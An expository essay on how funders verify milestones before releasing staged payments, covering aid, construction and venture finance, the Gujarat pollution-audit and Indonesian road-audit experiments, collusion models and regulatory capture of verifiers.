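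Even by the survey figures, 7.4 million more children received their third dose in the countries Gavi paid. Gavi spent about $39 on each of them instead of the intended $20, though some would have received the vaccine anyway. The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring of Immunization* (2008) warned against treating the overreporting as proof that paying for performance is foolish. It recommended better checks on reported results and perhaps penalties for persistent gaming.

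### What an honest verifier can catch

A verifier's honesty depends partly on who appoints and pays it, but even a verifier that reports everything it finds will miss some gaming.

Independent verification can catch false reporting if it uses more than the recipient's own records. Gavi's early checks followed the data trail in four health districts per country, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted by the blog Malaria Matters. An auditor who does this can discover that a district added a thousand children between the clinic registers and the report to the ministry, but not that a nurse ticked the box without giving the injection, because the register and the report agree. A household survey can reveal that, but with two surveys every five years, the result may arrive long after the payment. Surveys also have a margin of error, which makes small exaggerations hard to prove.

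Front-loading is easy to catch before the parties sign the contract but much harder afterwards. A consultant who prices each item independently will see that $200,000 of foundations are priced at $300,000. If the same consultant first sees the project on a site visit, they will find that the foundations are there, the work is sound and the agreed price is due.

Whether a verifier catches window dressing depends on its instructions. Suppose it is asked only to certify that a company has reached $2 million in annual recurring revenue. If the customer contracts are genuine, it has to certify the figure, even if the founder halved the product's price to win them. A verifier with wider instructions can look at the discounts, cancellations in the following months and how many users come back. But founders learn which figures verifiers examine and can start dressing those up too. Checking some things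 the founder did not expect helps, as does waiting a quarter before paying.

Better verification of a milestone doesn't prevent neglect of work the milestone leaves out, because the recipient has still met the milestone. An inspector counting kilometres of resurfaced road may report that the drains are blocked, but the donor still owes the money. To protect the drains, the donor has to add a condition for them, pay less per kilometre, or make part of the money depend on a broader judgement of the road. It has to do this before the work starts, while it can still change the terms.

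## Verifier independence

A verifier that finds a problem may have reasons not to report it. A verifier is independent to the extent that the recipient does not control who chooses it, who pays it, who can dismiss it, what it may see or what it may publish.

### Four verifiers compared

| | Lender's inspector | Certifying architect | Venture investor judging its own milestones | Aid verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
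| Who chooses it? | The lender | The building's owner, usually also the borrower | The investment contract gives it the role | Donor and government agree on it in the verification protocol |
| Who pays it? | The lender, which often passes the fee on to the borrower | The owner | It bears its own costs | The donor or the government |
| Who can dismiss it? | The lender | The owner | Nobody, though the founder can sue | Whoever holds its contract or employs its staff |
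| What may it see? | The site on visiting days, and the draw paperwork | The plans, and the work on periodic visits | Whatever its board seat and contract allow | The records, sites and people that the protocol covers |
| What may it publish? | Usually only a private report to the lender | A certificate for the owner and builder | It need not publish anything | Usually a report to both sides, which may stay private |

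The architect's independence depends on which payment is at issue. The lender pays the owner, and the owner pays the builder. The builder has no power over the architect, so the owner can rely on the architect's certificate when paying the builder. But the lender relies on the same certificate when it pays the owner, who chose the architect. This often does little harm, since owners don't want to pay for missing steel any more than lenders do. It matters more when an owner is short of cash and needs the next draw to keep the site open. A lender can instead send its own inspector, whom the owner can't dismiss.

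Neither the inspector nor the architect watches the work every day. isurv's case summary for surveyors, *East Ham Court v Bernard Sunley*, explains that an architect who visits periodically may miss a defect without being negligent.

A venture investor that judges its own milestones doesn't depend on the founder, but it has a stake in the verdict, since a harsh verdict lets it leave the deal. It is often well informed about the business, because venture contracts, as Kaplan and Strömberg describe them, allocate board seats and votes separately from rights to the company's cash. Even an investor with a small share of the profits can therefore sit on the board.

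Verifiers vary most in aid programs. *Results-Based Financing in Mozambique's Central Medical Store* reports that staff of the donor, the United States Agency for International Development, checked the store's results every quarter against a standard checklist. GPRBA's *Independent Verification* describes a project in Indonesia that trained the government's internal auditors as verification agents. The recipient employs the internal auditors but has no authority over the donor's staff.

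### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The most direct evidence on who should choose and pay a verifier comes from environmental regulation. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for inaccurate reports.

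Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. For what they were paid, many auditors could not have taken all the samples they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

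- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and nothing from the plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. These colleges never audited plants of this type themselves.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay did not change.

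Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants that were still under the old rules. The auditors of those plants did not know the back-checks were coming, and the results did not affect their pay.

The back-checks showed that auditors chosen by the plants underreported pollution under the old system. The legal limit for suspended particles, a common form of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors put 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. The auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks.

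The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit but the back-checks did not, so the auditors seem to have chosen figures that showed the plant obeying the law without attracting attention. A cluster alone would not prove dishonesty, because a plant might clean up only as much as the law requires, or a regulator under industry pressure might set the limit where most plants can just meet it. In either case, though, the back-checks would have clustered there too. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found, perhaps because inventing a routine figure was cheaper than measuring carefully.

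Across all pollutants, plant-chosen auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks. Under the new rules, the gap was about 5 points, which meant roughly 80% fewer false passes. Some false reporting continued, as assigned auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when it worked under the new rules, so the change did not come from hiring better auditors.

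About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Several very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1% of readings are capped.

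The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants had the strongest reason to cut pollution, since honest reports were most likely to get them penalized. The regulator warned of closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

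Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four parts of the new rules contributed, because every plant in the treatment group was subject to all four. Testing every combination would take 16 groups, with only about 30 plants in each. The parts also reinforce one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still win more clients. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory tests would have a reason to skip them.

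When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose sharply, by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends. The bonus may have caused this rise, but all the auditors in the treatment group became eligible for it at once, so something else that changed for them at the start of that year could have caused part of the rise.

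The researchers' cost figures suggest that higher fees alone were not enough. Doing the work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the results, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. In the second year, a dishonest auditor could lose up to 17,500 rupees in accuracy pay, still less than the average saving from not taking samples. Auditors probably also feared losing future work if a back-check exposed them.

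The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits from lower pollution of $7,300. According to 3ie, a research funder that supported the study, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking of auditors' work in January 2015.

### Village roads in Indonesia

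A second experiment tested verification in staged aid itself. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road. The money came from a national programme funded by a World Bank loan, and a typical village received about $8,800. The programme paid 40% at the start, 40% later and 20% at the end. To receive the second and third tranches, the villagers in charge of the road had to explain their spending to an open village meeting and win its approval.

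The meeting was therefore the verifier, and the people it was supposed to check had considerable influence over it. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally sent the invitations. Usually only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, and most of those who came were from the village elite.

Olken compared two ways to strengthen the checks. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction that the national audit agency would certainly inspect their project, compared with a normal chance of about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. The village could not choose, pay or dismiss the auditors.

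The other approach gave ordinary villagers a larger role. In some villages, Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In others, it attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation and had a summary of the replies read out at the meeting.

Olken estimated how much money had gone missing without relying on the auditors. After construction, engineers dug ten square holes in each road, 40 centimetres on a side, and measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had actually cost and compared that with what the village said it had spent. Some sand always blows away or sinks into the ground, so the team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

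About 27.7% of reported spending on the road was missing in villages with the usual low chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. Olken estimated the reduction at between 8 and 9 percentage points in most of his calculations, though at about 5 in one. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, since missing spending fell as much in villages that auditors visited only after construction as in those they also visited during it.

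The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither they nor the comment forms clearly reduced total missing money. The average reductions, between 1.5 and 3 percentage points, could be due to chance. Invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 points, but they did not reduce missing materials, and materials were a much larger part of the budget. Workers have a personal reason to complain when their wages disappear, while thinner gravel harms everyone a little.

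The effect of the comment forms depended on who handed them out. When schools distributed them, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 points, though the evidence was statistically borderline in some calculations. When neighbourhood heads connected to the village government distributed them, missing spending did not fall, and the replies were more favourable even though more money was missing. Local officials could apparently weaken a check on their own project by choosing who received a form, even though every answer was anonymous.

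Guaranteed audits still left almost a fifth of the spending unexplained. Villages that scored better on the auditors' administrative checklist also had less money missing, so the auditors were not simply corrupt. They reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were usually lapses such as a missing receipt or an improper tender, which were not enough to prosecute anyone. Audits seemed to work best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken's estimates imply that missing spending there fell to about 6%. Reading the findings aloud may matter more when the audience will soon vote.

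Officials may also have found another way to benefit, since the auditors did not check who got jobs on the road. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to work on the project, and relatives of the project head 14 points more likely. About 30% of households overall had someone working on it. Olken acknowledges that a nervous project head might hire relatives simply because they work hard or can be trusted. But people with many other social ties did not receive the same advantage, which makes favouritism somewhat more likely.

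Like Duflo and colleagues, Olken measured a short-run effect. If the same auditors returned to the same villages every year, officials might learn whom to bribe, and the auditors could gradually become less independent.

### Making the certifier liable

Both experiments worked mainly by taking decisions about the verifier away from the recipient. Courts can also hold a verifier liable for a careless verdict, even if one of the parties chose the verifier.

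English law moved in that direction when the House of Lords decided *Sutcliffe v. Thackrah and others* (1974). The owner of a new house had hired a firm of architects to certify the value of completed work, which determined how much he should pay the builder. The firm's architect knew that some of the work was defective but did not tell the colleague who valued it, and the owner overpaid on two certificates. The builder later went into liquidation, so the owner could not get the money back and sued the architects. The parties agreed that damages would be £2,000, about 9% of the price of the house, if the architects were liable.

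The architects relied on a 1901 decision that an architect who had to be fair to both owner and builder was a kind of arbitrator, and therefore immune from negligence claims. Lord Reid rejected this reasoning. An arbitrator decides a dispute that both sides have submitted, after hearing their evidence. An architect investigates the work alone, usually before any dispute exists, and has a contract only with the owner. The duty to be fair therefore did not remove the duty to be careful. Estates Gazette similarly describes the two duties as compatible.

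The same judgment shows how someone paid by one party can still owe fairness to the other. The architect must follow the owner's instructions on many matters, but must form an independent opinion on questions such as whether work is defective or a delay is excusable. The owner and builder make their contract on that understanding. If the builder thinks a certificate is too low, the standard contract in the case lets the builder request arbitration.

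Liability deters a false pass when the expected damages exceed what the certifier gains. Suppose an inflated certificate would bring an architect $20,000 of future work and cost the client $500,000. If the client could recover the full loss, a 4% chance of a successful claim would cancel the gain. Insurance weakens this effect because the insurer pays most of the damages, although a claim may raise the architect's later premiums.

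The person who suffers the loss must also be able to sue the verifier. In Gujarat, a false pass helped the plant that paid for it and harmed people downstream, who had no contract with the auditor and would have struggled to prove their loss. A construction lender may face a milder version of this problem because the architect's contract is with the borrower, but the lender can ask the architect for a separate written undertaking before it lends.

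Liability can also make certifiers too cautious. In the 1974 case, an owner could recover damages from an architect whose certificate was too high, but the judges left open whether an architect owed the builder any duty when a certificate was too low. An architect worried about lawsuits might therefore undervalue work.

### Giving the verifier a neutral stake

A fixed fee removes the reward for a false pass, but it gives the verifier little reason to look closely. Admati and Pfleiderer (1994), in *Robust Financial Contracting and the Role of Venture Capitalists*, studied an investor that knows a company from the inside and has to decide whether it should get more money. They proved that, in their model, this investor always makes the best decision only if it receives a fixed share of the project's final payoff and pays the same share of every later investment.

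Suppose the next stage costs *I* and the insider expects it to bring in *V*. The project should continue if *V* is greater than *I*. An insider who receives a fraction *f* of the payoff and pays a fraction *g* of the cost gains *fV* − *gI* from continuing. If *f* and *g* are equal, this is *f*(*V* − *I*), which is positive exactly when the project is worth continuing.

If an insider's share of the payoff differs from their share of the cost, they can favor continuing a bad project or abandoning a good one. Suppose the next stage costs $10 million and will bring in only $8 million. An insider who receives 40% of the payoff and pays 10% of the cost gains $2.2 million from continuing, although the project as a whole loses $2 million. With 40% of both, the insider would lose $800,000 by continuing and so prefers to stop. Now suppose the payoff would be $15 million. An insider who receives 40%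 of the payoff but pays the whole cost would lose $4 million by continuing, and so would abandon a good project.

The same arrangement removes the insider's reason to mislead new investors about what the new shares are worth. Suppose outsiders and the insider together pay $10 million for new shares that the insider knows are worth $7 million. The existing owners gain the extra $3 million. An insider with 40% of the old shares gets $1.2 million of that gain, but loses the same amount by buying 40% of the new shares.

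Real venture contracts only partly resemble this. *Robust security design* reports that convertible preferred stock was the most common security in Kaplan and Strömberg's sample of 213 investments. Like a convertible loan, it typically lets investors choose between repayment and a share of the company, so an investor can prefer a safe exit to a gamble with a higher expected value.

For example, an investor may be entitled to the first $5 million or to 40% of the company, whichever is worth more. Selling the company today would bring in $5 million, and the investor would get all of it. Continuing, at no further cost, gives an even chance of $14 million or nothing. The expected value of continuing is $7 million, but the investor's share averages only $2.8 million. If that investor also decides whether the company has met its milestone, it stands to gain $2.2 million by finding that it has not.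 An investor with only a 40% share would get $2 million from a sale and an average of $2.8 million from continuing, so it would want to continue.

A fixed fraction also works only for effects that show up in the project's profits. It would not have made a Gujarat auditor care about the river, and an aid programme usually has no profits to share.

### What verification costs

Independent verification can take a large part of a programme's budget. *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing* examined a scheme in Benin that paid health facilities for results. Between July 2013 and June 2014, the scheme paid facilities about $1.94 million and spent about $958,000 on verification, or roughly 50 cents for every dollar paid out. The $958,000 excludes the time that health officials and programme staff spent on verification.

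Verification is expensive partly because it involves so many checks. *Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health* describes three layers of checks in a typical programme. District or provincial supervisors visit every facility monthly or quarterly to check the reported numbers, and district teams assess quality every quarter. An outside organisation then rechecks a sample of facilities and may contact patients to ask whether they received the care on record.

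*Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results*, a study of Zimbabwe, treats patient interviews as a separate check from reviewing records. These interviews work much like the household surveys in vaccination aid, and they can be expensive. In Benin, 61% of the verification money went to the community organisations responsible for checking with patients, and 39% to the agency running the scheme.

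Another programme in Benin used a cheaper method. According to *Performance-Based Financing to Strengthen the Health System in Benin*, the programme spent about €107,000 on peer review in 2016 and €29,000 on further checks by groups of health service users. That comes to about 8 cents for each of the 1.76 million people in the area. Peer reviewers probably cost less because they already work in the health system, but they may hesitate to criticise colleagues who could later review them. The figures don't show whether peer reviewers missed more false claims.

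There is little evidence on whether verification is good value for money. *Cost–effectiveness of results-based financing, Zambia* reports that about half of all spending in a randomised trial went to incentive payments and equivalent grants for comparison clinics, but it does not separate verification from the other costs. In *Verification in results-based financing for health*, Vergeer, Heard and colleagues found little evidence on how different verification strategies affect what verifiers find. A programme may therefore pay for frequent visits without knowing whether fewer would be enough.

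Olken's audits were much cheaper relative to the money they protected. Each cost about $335, less than 4% of the average project, and reduced theft by an estimated $468. One reason is that checking a single road worth almost $9,000 takes less work per dollar than confirming thousands of small payments for vaccinations and clinic visits.

Random checks can reduce the cost further if cheating carries a penalty. Suppose a clinic can claim $100 for treatments it never gave. If a verifier checks the claim with probability *p*, and a clinic caught cheating must repay the money plus a fine *F*, the clinic's expected gain is 100(1 − *p*) − *pF*. With a fine of $400, checking 20% of claims removes the expected gain. With no fine, the clinic expects to profit unless the verifier checks every claim. This assumes that a check always exposes a false claim and that the funder imposes the fine.

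### A verifier with no ties, and one with full access

Suppose one verifier has no connection to the recipient but may read only documents the recipient selects. It notices 30% of serious failures and reports all of those it notices. A second verifier can inspect everything and talk to anyone, but the recipient hires it and can replace it. It notices every serious failure but reports only 30% of them. If 40% of projects are bad and every good project passes, about 32% of the projects each verifier passes will be bad.

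The share of failures that reaches the funder is the share the verifier notices multiplied by the share of those it reports, so raising one does little if the other is close to zero. If a verifier has no ties to the recipient but only reads documents, paying it from a central fund would not help it notice more. If the verifier is the recipient's employee, more site visits would not make it more candid. The auditors in Gujarat's original system were close to the second case. They could enter the plant and sample its emissions, but those who took samples could still report a different number.

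A recipient can control the verdict of a verifier with no financial tie to it by selecting documents that hide its failures. The definition of independence should therefore include access to information, because people would often call this verifier independent on financial grounds alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faces the same question whenever a developer decides which internal information it may see.

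Some limits on access don't come from dependence. An inspector can't see steel that is already inside concrete, and Olken needed engineers with digging tools to find missing gravel. An earlier visit or a bigger budget can solve these problems. But when the recipient refuses access, the funder has to secure it in the contract, preferably before paying the first tranche.

Good access can also create ties that don't appear in the verifier's contract. In *Practitioner Insights*, Mohammad describes how the consultancy Oxford Policy Management verified results for British aid to a cash-transfer programme in Pakistan. The verifiers used the programme's internal reviews as well as their own field surveys, and found a "champion" inside the organisation for each indicator. They chose not to act as inspectors. They also helped plan staff training around the payment conditions, although their contract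 with the British aid department did not require it.

Mohammad argues that this cooperation produced better data and helped the organisation improve. Both seem plausible, since staff who trust a verifier are more likely to explain a confusing record. But a verifier that helped plan the training may find it harder to report that the training failed. Mohammad was also a senior consultant at the firm and so had an interest in the method. A funder could get much of the benefit of cooperation by paying one team to advise the recipient and another, with the same access, to decide whether the recipient has met the condition.

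## Capture of verifiers, funders and terms

Capture is the gradual shift of a verifier, a funder's staff or the terms of an agreement towards the recipient's interest. In one form, a verifier who starts with no ties to the recipient grows lenient after years of working with it. Suppose a lender sends the same inspector to one builder's sites for six years. In the first year, the inspector refuses to approve a loan payment because the waterproofing is unfinished. In the sixth, the inspector finds the same problem but accepts the builder's promise to finish the work next week, and approves the payment without returning to check. The builder has paid the inspector nothing, and the inspector may sincerely believe the decision was fair.

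Bribery means trading a favour for a particular verdict. A recipient can capture a verifier with bribes, but friendship, a shared outlook or the hope of a future job can have the same effect. Capture also differs from dependence that exists from the start. The polluting plants in Gujarat already chose and paid their auditors, so they had no need to win them over gradually.

A verifier who rightly passes a good recipient ten times in a row has the same record as a captured one. To help tell them apart, the funder can have a second verifier, who doesn't know the recipients, recheck some of the work. If the second verifier is stricter about every recipient, the two may have different standards, but if the second is stricter only about the recipient the first has known for years, capture is more likely.

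Capture can happen in three places. The verifier may stop reporting failures. The funder's staff may release the money despite an accurate report of a failure. Or the recipient may have negotiated a condition so easy that there is no failure to report. A serious problem stops payment only if the condition covers it, the verifier reports it and the staff act on the report. If each of these happens 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about half of serious problems stop payment.

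### The price of an honest report

Jean Tirole set out the standard economic model of collusion between a verifier and the party it checks in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In the terms used here, a funder can't see how a recipient's project is going and relies on a verifier, who sometimes finds proof and sometimes finds nothing. The verifier can hide proof but can't forge it. When it finds proof of failure, the recipient is willing to pay the verifier to claim it found nothing.

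Suppose a passing verdict is worth *S* to the recipient, who will give up as much as *S* to get it. The verifier receives less than that because the two have to keep the deal secret, and a disguised favour, such as an unnecessary consulting contract, usually costs more to give than it is worth to receive. Later versions of the model account for this loss. If a fraction *k* of what the recipient gives up reaches the verifier, the best offer is worth *kS* to the verifier, so it reports the failure only if doing so is worth at least *kS* to it.

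With *S* at $5 million and *k* at 0.1, an honest adverse report must be worth $500,000 to the verifier. The funder could offer that as a bonus, paid only when the verifier finds a failure, because each such report would save it a $5 million tranche. If *S* is $5 billion, the reward must be $500 million, far more than any inspection fee. A funder about to lose $5 billion might still come out ahead by paying it, but a regulator protecting the public has no such saving to pay it from.

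Large bonuses also work only if the verifier can't forge evidence, as Tirole assumes. When the verdict is partly a matter of judgement, a verifier who earns $500,000 for each project it fails has a reason to fail good projects, or to threaten to fail them unless the recipient pays.

Another option is to reduce *S* instead of raising the verifier's reward. Laffont and Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, concluded that organisations should respond to the danger of capture by reducing the stakes interest groups have in the decision. In the earlier example of $20 million for enrolling 200,000 more children, suppose the verifier finds only 190,000. If the payment is all-or-nothing, the missing 10,000 children cost the government $20 million, and with *k* at 0.1 an honest report has to be worth $2 million to the verifier. If the payment is proportional, they cost the government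 $1 million, and an honest report has to be worth only $100,000. Lower stakes can also reduce effort, though. Laffont and Tirole found that the threat of regulators protecting producers leads to weaker performance incentives for regulated firms.

A verifier may report a failure even without a bonus, since it could lose clients or have to pay a fine if someone later discovers that it kept quiet. If the chance of discovery is *d* and the loss is *L*, the funder has to offer a bonus of only *kS* − *dL*. With a 25% chance of discovery, a verifier with $2 million to lose needs no bonus to report honestly on a $5 million tranche. On a $5 billion decision with the same chance of discovery, the verifier would need to have $2 billion to lose.

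Even a very valuable reputation may not be enough to keep a verifier honest, because the people who make the decisions don't bear the whole loss if that reputation is ruined. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron. Enron paid the firm $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did.

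Adding verifiers raises the cost of a cover-up. If five verifiers find the same failure and any one can report it, the recipient has to pay all five to stay silent. Each therefore needs only a fifth of the reward a single verifier would need, or $100,000 in the first example. Adding verifiers helps less if only one of the five notices the failure, or if all of them hope to work for the recipient later.

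The recipient can also pay the verifier in advance not to monitor. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds such deals to Tirole's model and finds that the funder can ignore them if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose an inspection costs the verifier *c* and finds a failure with probability *x*. Inspecting earns the verifier *xw* − *c* on average, where *w* is the reward for reporting a failure, while a deal not to inspect is worth up to *kxS*. To prevent the deal, the reward therefore has to be at least *kS* + *c*/*x*. If an inspection costs $40,000, *c*/*x* is $50,000 when inspections find a failure 80% of the time, but $800,000, more than the original reward, when they find one 5% of the time.

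Tirole also assumed that the verifier and the recipient keep their promises to each other, although no court would enforce a deal to hide a failure. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) replaced this assumption with repeated dealings between the two sides. A recipient that breaks its promise this year can't expect leniency next year, so each side has a reason to honour the arrangement. In Martimort's model, the long-run outcome depends partly on how much each party values the future. A verifier who expects twenty more years with the same recipient has much more to gain from such an arrangement than one on its last assignment.

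A firm can make its reward more credible by offering a job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, showed that a firm may prefer promising regulators lucrative future jobs to paying them secretly, because everyone can see whether it hires the lenient ones. A legal reward probably also wastes less of its value than a hidden one. If that raised *k* from 0.1 to 0.5, an honest report on the $5 million tranche would have to be worth $2.5 million to the verifier. De Chiara and Schwarz also found that restricting such jobs according to what the regulator reported is usually more efficient than banning them all. Such a rule might let a regulator join a firm at once after failing it but require a wait after passing it.

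All these models describe verifiers who know of or suspect a failure and take bribes to stay silent. They don't cover an inspector who has gradually come to see a building site as the builder does. If that inspector no longer regards unfinished waterproofing as a failure, a bonus for reporting failures has little effect.

### Pressure to release the money

In Tirole's model, the funder always wants to know about a failure. A funder's employees may not want to, especially if they arranged the deal or their careers depend on how much they lend.

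The World Bank found this problem among its own staff. In 1992, an internal review led by Willi Wapenhans, a Bank vice president, described an "approval culture" in which staff gained more from getting new loans approved than from making existing projects work. The share of newly reviewed projects that the Bank's evaluators rated unsatisfactory had risen from 15% in 1981 to 37.5% in 1991. The approval culture doesn't explain all of that rise, since a debt crisis and falling commodity prices also hurt many borrowers in the same decade.

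Plans to expand a type of aid can add to the pressure, because an official who is expected to find more operations has less reason to reject one with weak conditions. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, the Bank raised the ceiling on Program-for-Results from 5% to 15% of its lending in 2015, when none of the operations had yet closed. Britain's aid department then announced plans to put up to 30% of its funding into results-based aid. A ceiling doesn't oblige anyone to lend, though, and the Bank may have raised it because governments liked the instrument.

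Borrowers can also choose a different loan. Gelb, Diofasi and Postel (2016), in *Program for Results*, examined the first 35 operations, worth $8.1 billion, and pointed out that a country got no additional money by choosing this instrument and could still take a traditional investment or policy loan, avoiding the risk of missing results-based payments. That weakens Bank staff's position in negotiations, because a government that dislikes a demanding condition can ask the Bank for an easier loan. Gelb and Hashmi had speculated that the Bank might need to limit its other instruments deliberately if it wanted results-based lending to become the norm.

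A construction loan officer faces similar temptations. Suppose an inspector reports that the building is two months behind schedule and the money left won't finish it. Refusing the next draw could stop the work, anger a regular customer and show that the officer recommended a bad loan. Paying it postpones all three, and the market may improve in the meantime. The OCC advises separating the staff who approve draws from those who brought in the loan, which would guard against this. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often officers override inspection reports.

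Research on the original decision to lend does show that pay matters. Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a large American bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from fixed salaries to pay based partly on lending volume. Those officers approved more and larger loans, and more of the loans defaulted. Officers deciding on a later draw may be under even more pressure to approve it, since a refusal can expose their own mistake in approving the loan.

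### Easy conditions

A recipient that negotiates an easy condition has no need to influence the verifier or the funder's staff later, because the money will be released even if the verifier is honest and the staff are strict.

Several reviews have found many conditions that look easy to meet, but they don't establish how the conditions came to be that way. Early Program-for-Results operations, for example, often paid for actions. The Global Partnership for Education's *Review of Design and Implementation Experiences of GPE Variable Part Financing* (2020) covers 73 strategies that countries had linked to part of their grants from this international fund for schooling. More than two-thirds dealt with primary school access and completion, learning assessment systems, teachers' professional development or teacher allocation. A country can build an assessment system without its pupils learning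 more.

The review also found that the strategies reflected the countries' own priorities. This is consistent with governments having steered the fund towards conditions they could easily meet, but also with both sides having sensibly chosen reforms the governments cared about. Gelb, Diofasi and Postel found that the World Bank's operations varied greatly in how they divided payments among types of indicator, so the Bank did not impose the same mix on everyone. Showing that governments bargained the conditions down would require comparing early drafts with the signed agreements and finding out who asked for each change.

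A high pass rate doesn't prove that a target is lenient. Suppose a tranche is worth $5 million to the recipient and working hard costs $2 million. One target gives the recipient a 90% chance of passing with little work and 95% with hard work. Working hard adds only $250,000 to the expected payment, so the recipient does little work and passes 90% of the time. Another target gives a 30% chance with little work and 90% with hard work. Working hard now adds $3 million, so the recipient works hard and also passes 90% of the time. The pass rates are the same, but only the second target is realistic in the useful sense that the recipient can meet it but probably won't without working hard.

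The funder therefore needs to estimate what recipients would achieve without much extra effort. If enrolment is already rising by 40,000 children a year, a funder that pays for 200,000 more in five years is paying for the existing trend. Similar districts outside the programme can provide another estimate. Changes to targets after signing can also help show whether the funder has been captured. Floods or a war can justify lowering a target, so a funder that lowers targets only for such reasons isn't necessarily captured. But if it regularly lowers targets that recipients are about to miss and never raises the ones they reach early, the terms are drifting in the recipients' favour.

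Technical detail makes this drift harder for outsiders to notice. Laffont and Tirole found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation. They measured inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than the outside body monitoring it. A ministry that wants an easy target likewise gains from a definition that only its own statisticians understand. Laffont and Tirole's companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), considers regulators who may identify with the industry. It also considers public hearings where advocacy groups can try to change a proposed rule. The value of such hearings depends partly on how effective the groups are. A donor could similarly publish draft indicators before it signs, so that teachers or health workers could point out any target their districts have already reached.

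Fixed exemptions are easier to check than individually negotiated ones. The Global Partnership for Education's review notes that countries not using results-based funding included those with grants below $5 million and those in highly fragile conditions. Anyone can check the size of a grant, but a ministry can dispute whether its country is fragile.

### Examiners who work inside banks

American bank regulators have long stationed examiners in the offices of the largest banks. These examiners can attend meetings, ask follow-up questions the same day and learn things that nobody wrote down. Evaluators placed inside AI companies would have the same advantages, but like bank examiners, they might grow close to the people they oversee.

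David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, studied examiners for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of those banks. Beim (2014) told the Senate that an earlier study had encouraged examiners to consider each bank's strategy for making money and the risks it would probably bring. An examiner who works inside the bank is well placed to understand that strategy. In late spring 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, invited Beim to carry out a new project on systemic risk.

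Beim's report that year described a culture of deference. Examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs and often thought avoiding confrontation would help, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. Some of the people Beim consulted believed this deference had made supervisors less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. If they were right, the examiners were losing some of the knowledge that was supposed to justify placing them inside the banks.

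One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation, reports that senior officers at the New York Fed asked Beim to remove the remark from a footnote. He refused. He thought they were embarrassed and said they gave no argument for removing it.

The supervisor had probably noticed habits that colleagues already had, since three weeks is hardly long enough to become close to a banker. Beim's report also criticised the New York Fed's culture as too risk-averse to respond quickly to new problems. If newcomers learn deference from their colleagues and managers, rotating examiners between banks won't remove it.

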